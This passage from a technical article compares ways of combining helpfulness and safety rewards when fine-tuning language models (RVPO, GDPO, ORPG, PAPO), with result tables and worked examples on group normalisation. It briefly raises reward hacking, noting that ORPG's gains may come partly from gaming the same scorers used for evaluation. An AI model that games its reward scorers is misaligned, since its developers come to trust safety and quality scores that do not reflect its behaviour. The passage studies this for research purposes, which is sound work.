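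The formula also determines how much a gain in one objective can offset a loss in another. A small change in a score affects the result in proportion to $e^{-kZ}$, so at $k=1$ safety has 88% of the influence on the full answer's advantage and helpfulness has 12%. However helpful a response is, its soft minimum can't exceed its lowest score by more than $(\ln M)/k$. With two objectives and $k=1$ that margin is 0.69, too little to raise the full answer to the partial answer's level. With 17 objectives it is 2.83, so failing one of many objectives lowers the result less, much as it did in Sparrow's geometric mean.

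*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same kind of formula for combining several reward models of one objective, the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues studied. A gap between those models' scores suggests an error, whereas helpfulness and safety scores can differ without either being wrong.

### Does the soft minimum help?

The main test of RVPO used medical questions. Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria that a good answer should meet. GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer met each criterion, and each verdict served as a separate reward. During the 300 training steps, $k$ rose from 0.5 to 2. The team then scored the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with their own grading criteria. The figures are averages over five training runs. "Best" is the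 highest of six evaluations in each run, and "final" is the score after the last step.

| Reward used in training | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest score | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
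| RVPO | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO beat GDPO at both model sizes, and the gap was by far the largest at the end of training. GDPO's final score at 14 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.084, twice its mean. Five runs would produce exactly these figures if four had collapsed to zero and one had stayed at 0.21. The soft minimum seems to have helped mainly by preventing such collapses.

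RVPO's lead over simpler methods is less certain. Asking the judge for a single overall score did almost as well as RVPO at the larger model's best checkpoint, and slightly better at the end of the smaller model's training. The team also chose the schedule for $k$ by its final HealthBench score at 7 billion parameters, so the comparison at that size favours RVPO. They ran each schedule once, and the final score was 0.204 when $k$ started at 0.5 and zero when it started at 1.

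Weighting the criteria by their importance ratings may have a similar effect, but only if the weights are applied after normalising, which would otherwise divide them out. When the team did this, GDPO's final score in a single run at 7 billion parameters rose from 0.026 to 0.213, just above RVPO's 0.204. GDPO's low score without weights may therefore come partly from treating minor criteria as equal to essential ones.

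On tool calling, which used only two rewards, models trained with RVPO learned the right format sooner than those trained with GDPO, but ended up about equally accurate. At 1.5 billion parameters, both methods averaged 71.9% accuracy. At 3 billion, GDPO averaged 80.7% and RVPO 80.4%.

A rule that concentrates on the lowest score could also concentrate on a broken scorer. To test this, the researchers picked one criterion on which the 3-billion-parameter model was weak and flipped the judge's verdicts on it half the time, making them random. This criterion got 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 2.10 times under the hard minimum. HealthBench scores hardly changed, but because the errors were random, the model could not learn to exploit them. A safety scorer that consistently rates some kinds of harmful text highly would be more worrying, because the soft minimum would give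 that score less weight and the high rating would hide the failure.

### Two tests on helpfulness and safety

None of these experiments set helpfulness against safety, but Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *ORPG*. They trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on about 51,000 ordinary instructions, with four responses to each prompt. One reward model scored helpfulness, and a cost model in the style of Safe RLHF scored harmlessness. They evaluated the trained model on 17,243 prompts from three datasets, two of which concerned safety.

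Their method combines the objectives later than GDPO does. For each small batch, it separately computes how the helpfulness and safety rewards would change the network's weights. If the two changes point in broadly the same direction, it reduces the influence of the larger one and keeps the total step the same size. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, much as SAVeR² did for safety and reasoning.

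| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO on the sum | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |
| ORPG without the rule for agreement | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| ORPG without the rule for conflict | 5.56 | 6.86 |

*GD²PO* (2026) is a variant of GDPO that filters out conflicting normalised scores. Neither method did much better than adding the scores, and GDPO's gain in harmlessness was smaller than the variation between training runs. ORPG clearly improved both scores. Most of the gain came from its rule for changes that agree, because helpfulness and safety rarely conflicted in this experiment. There were no conflicts in the first 66 steps, and conflicts affected 19% of updates after that.

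The two scores probably showed little conflict partly because of the prompts. A better answer to an ordinary instruction is often both more helpful and safer, and training included no separate set of dangerous requests. Training also had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, and the evaluation used the same two scorers as training, so some of the improvement could be reward hacking, which an independent judge could check.

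Fang and colleagues show that every ORPG update amounts to a weighted sum of the two objectives, with weights that the method recalculates each time. These weights depend only on the size and direction of the two proposed changes, whereas Safe RLHF adjusted its weight in response to a limit on harm. ORPG therefore doesn't require each response to be good on both objectives, and a very helpful response can still make up for being unsafe.

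A developer may instead want safety to come first. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a rule called PAPO for one primary and one auxiliary objective. With safety as the primary objective, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the combined advantage is

$$A=\begin{cases}A_s+\alpha A_h & \text{if } A_s \text{ and } A_h \text{ don't have opposite signs}\\[1mm] A_s\Big[1-\tanh\big(\alpha|A_h|/|A_s|\big)\Big] & \text{if they do.}\end{cases}$$

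For positive values, tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. A conflicting helpfulness score can therefore bring the safety advantage close to zero but can't change its sign, so any response safer than average ranks above any that is less safe than average.

With $\alpha=1$ and group-normalised scores, the refusal in the filing-cabinet example gets +0.24, the partial answer 0 and the full answer −0.24, so putting safety first favours the refusal. If the partial answer scored +1.5 on both objectives, it would be slightly above average on both and would score highest, with 0.22 against the refusal's 0.18. If it scored +0.5 on both, it would be slightly below average and would get −0.22, while the full answer would get −0.18. The guarantee doesn't cover two responses on the same side of the average, so helpfulness can still outweigh a large difference in safety between them.

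The team tested this priority on two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Training followed the Safe RLHF-V method, except that PAPO replaced the moving weight. The data was BeaverTails-V, about 30,000 pairs of responses with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Training used PPO instead of groups, with separate value estimates for the two objectives, and combined the advantages at every token. On roughly 590 held-out BeaverTails-V prompts and the 5,040 prompts of MM-SafetyBench, PAPO was the safest method and about as helpful as the best alternatives. The paper presents these results only as charts, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

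It gives exact figures for mathematics, where correctness was the primary objective and length the auxiliary one. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.4% accuracy before training, 59.9% with PAPO and 50.9% with GDPO. PAPO also kept more answers within the length limit than GDPO did. The GDPO runs apparently rewarded short answers even when they were wrong, although rewarding them only when they were correct had worked best in GDPO's own experiments.

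### Good only by comparison

A group-normalised safety score measures how a response compares with the others in its group, not whether it is safe. Safety scores of −6, −5 and −4 become −1, 0 and +1, and so do scores of +4, +5 and +6. The least dangerous of three dangerous responses therefore gets the same score as the safest of three safe ones. This wouldn't matter if safety were the only objective, since the safest response should win in both groups. With two objectives, it gives safety the wrong weight relative to helpfulness. In the log-sigmoid sum, which has a fixed reference, raising the safety score from −6 to −4 adds 1.98, while raising it from +4 to +6 adds 0.016. After group normalisation, both rises make up for the same loss of helpfulness.

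Applying the log-sigmoid before normalising doesn't restore the difference. Scores of +4, +5 and +6 become −0.018, −0.007 and −0.002, which are nearly equal, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives −1.11, +0.30 and +0.82. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes the same effect, in which a small bonus produces full-size advantages when nothing else varies within a group.

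When safety is a yes-or-no verdict, the penalty for an unsafe response depends on how many others in its group are also unsafe. If one of eight responses is unsafe, its normalised safety score is −2.47, and under equal weights no normalised helpfulness score in the group can outweigh that. If seven are unsafe, each of them gets only −0.35 and the safe one gets +2.47. GDPO can then reinforce an unsafe response that is only slightly more helpful than average, at least before the final normalisation across the batch.

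The soft minimum can make this worse. Suppose one of those seven unsafe responses is 1.5 standard deviations more helpful than average, while the only safe response is 0.5 below average. GDPO's average still ranks the safe response higher, at 0.99 to the unsafe one's 0.57. At $k=1$, RVPO ranks the unsafe response higher, at 0.19 to 0.14. The soft minimum gives more weight to a response's lower score, and the safe response's helpfulness is further below average than the unsafe response's safety, which is close to average because most of the group is unsafe.

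Making the helpfulness score conditional on the safety verdict fixes the problem in this example. The seven unsafe responses then score zero for helpfulness. If the safe response scores above zero, it gets +2.47 on both normalised scores and the others get −0.35 on both.

Girgis and colleagues restore a fixed standard in another way. They normalise each signal separately but, as in Safe RLHF, adjust the weight on each kind of violation during training. In one test, an agent crossing a grid was allowed to step on lava in at most 1% of episodes. Under such a limit, a model whose responses were mostly unsafe would face a growing penalty even if some of them scored well relative to the rest. In their experiments on the grid, simulated driving and mathematics, separate normalisation kept violation rates closer to their limits than normalising the sum did. Applied to a chat model, such a limit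 would still be an average, with the same loophole as in Safe RLHF.
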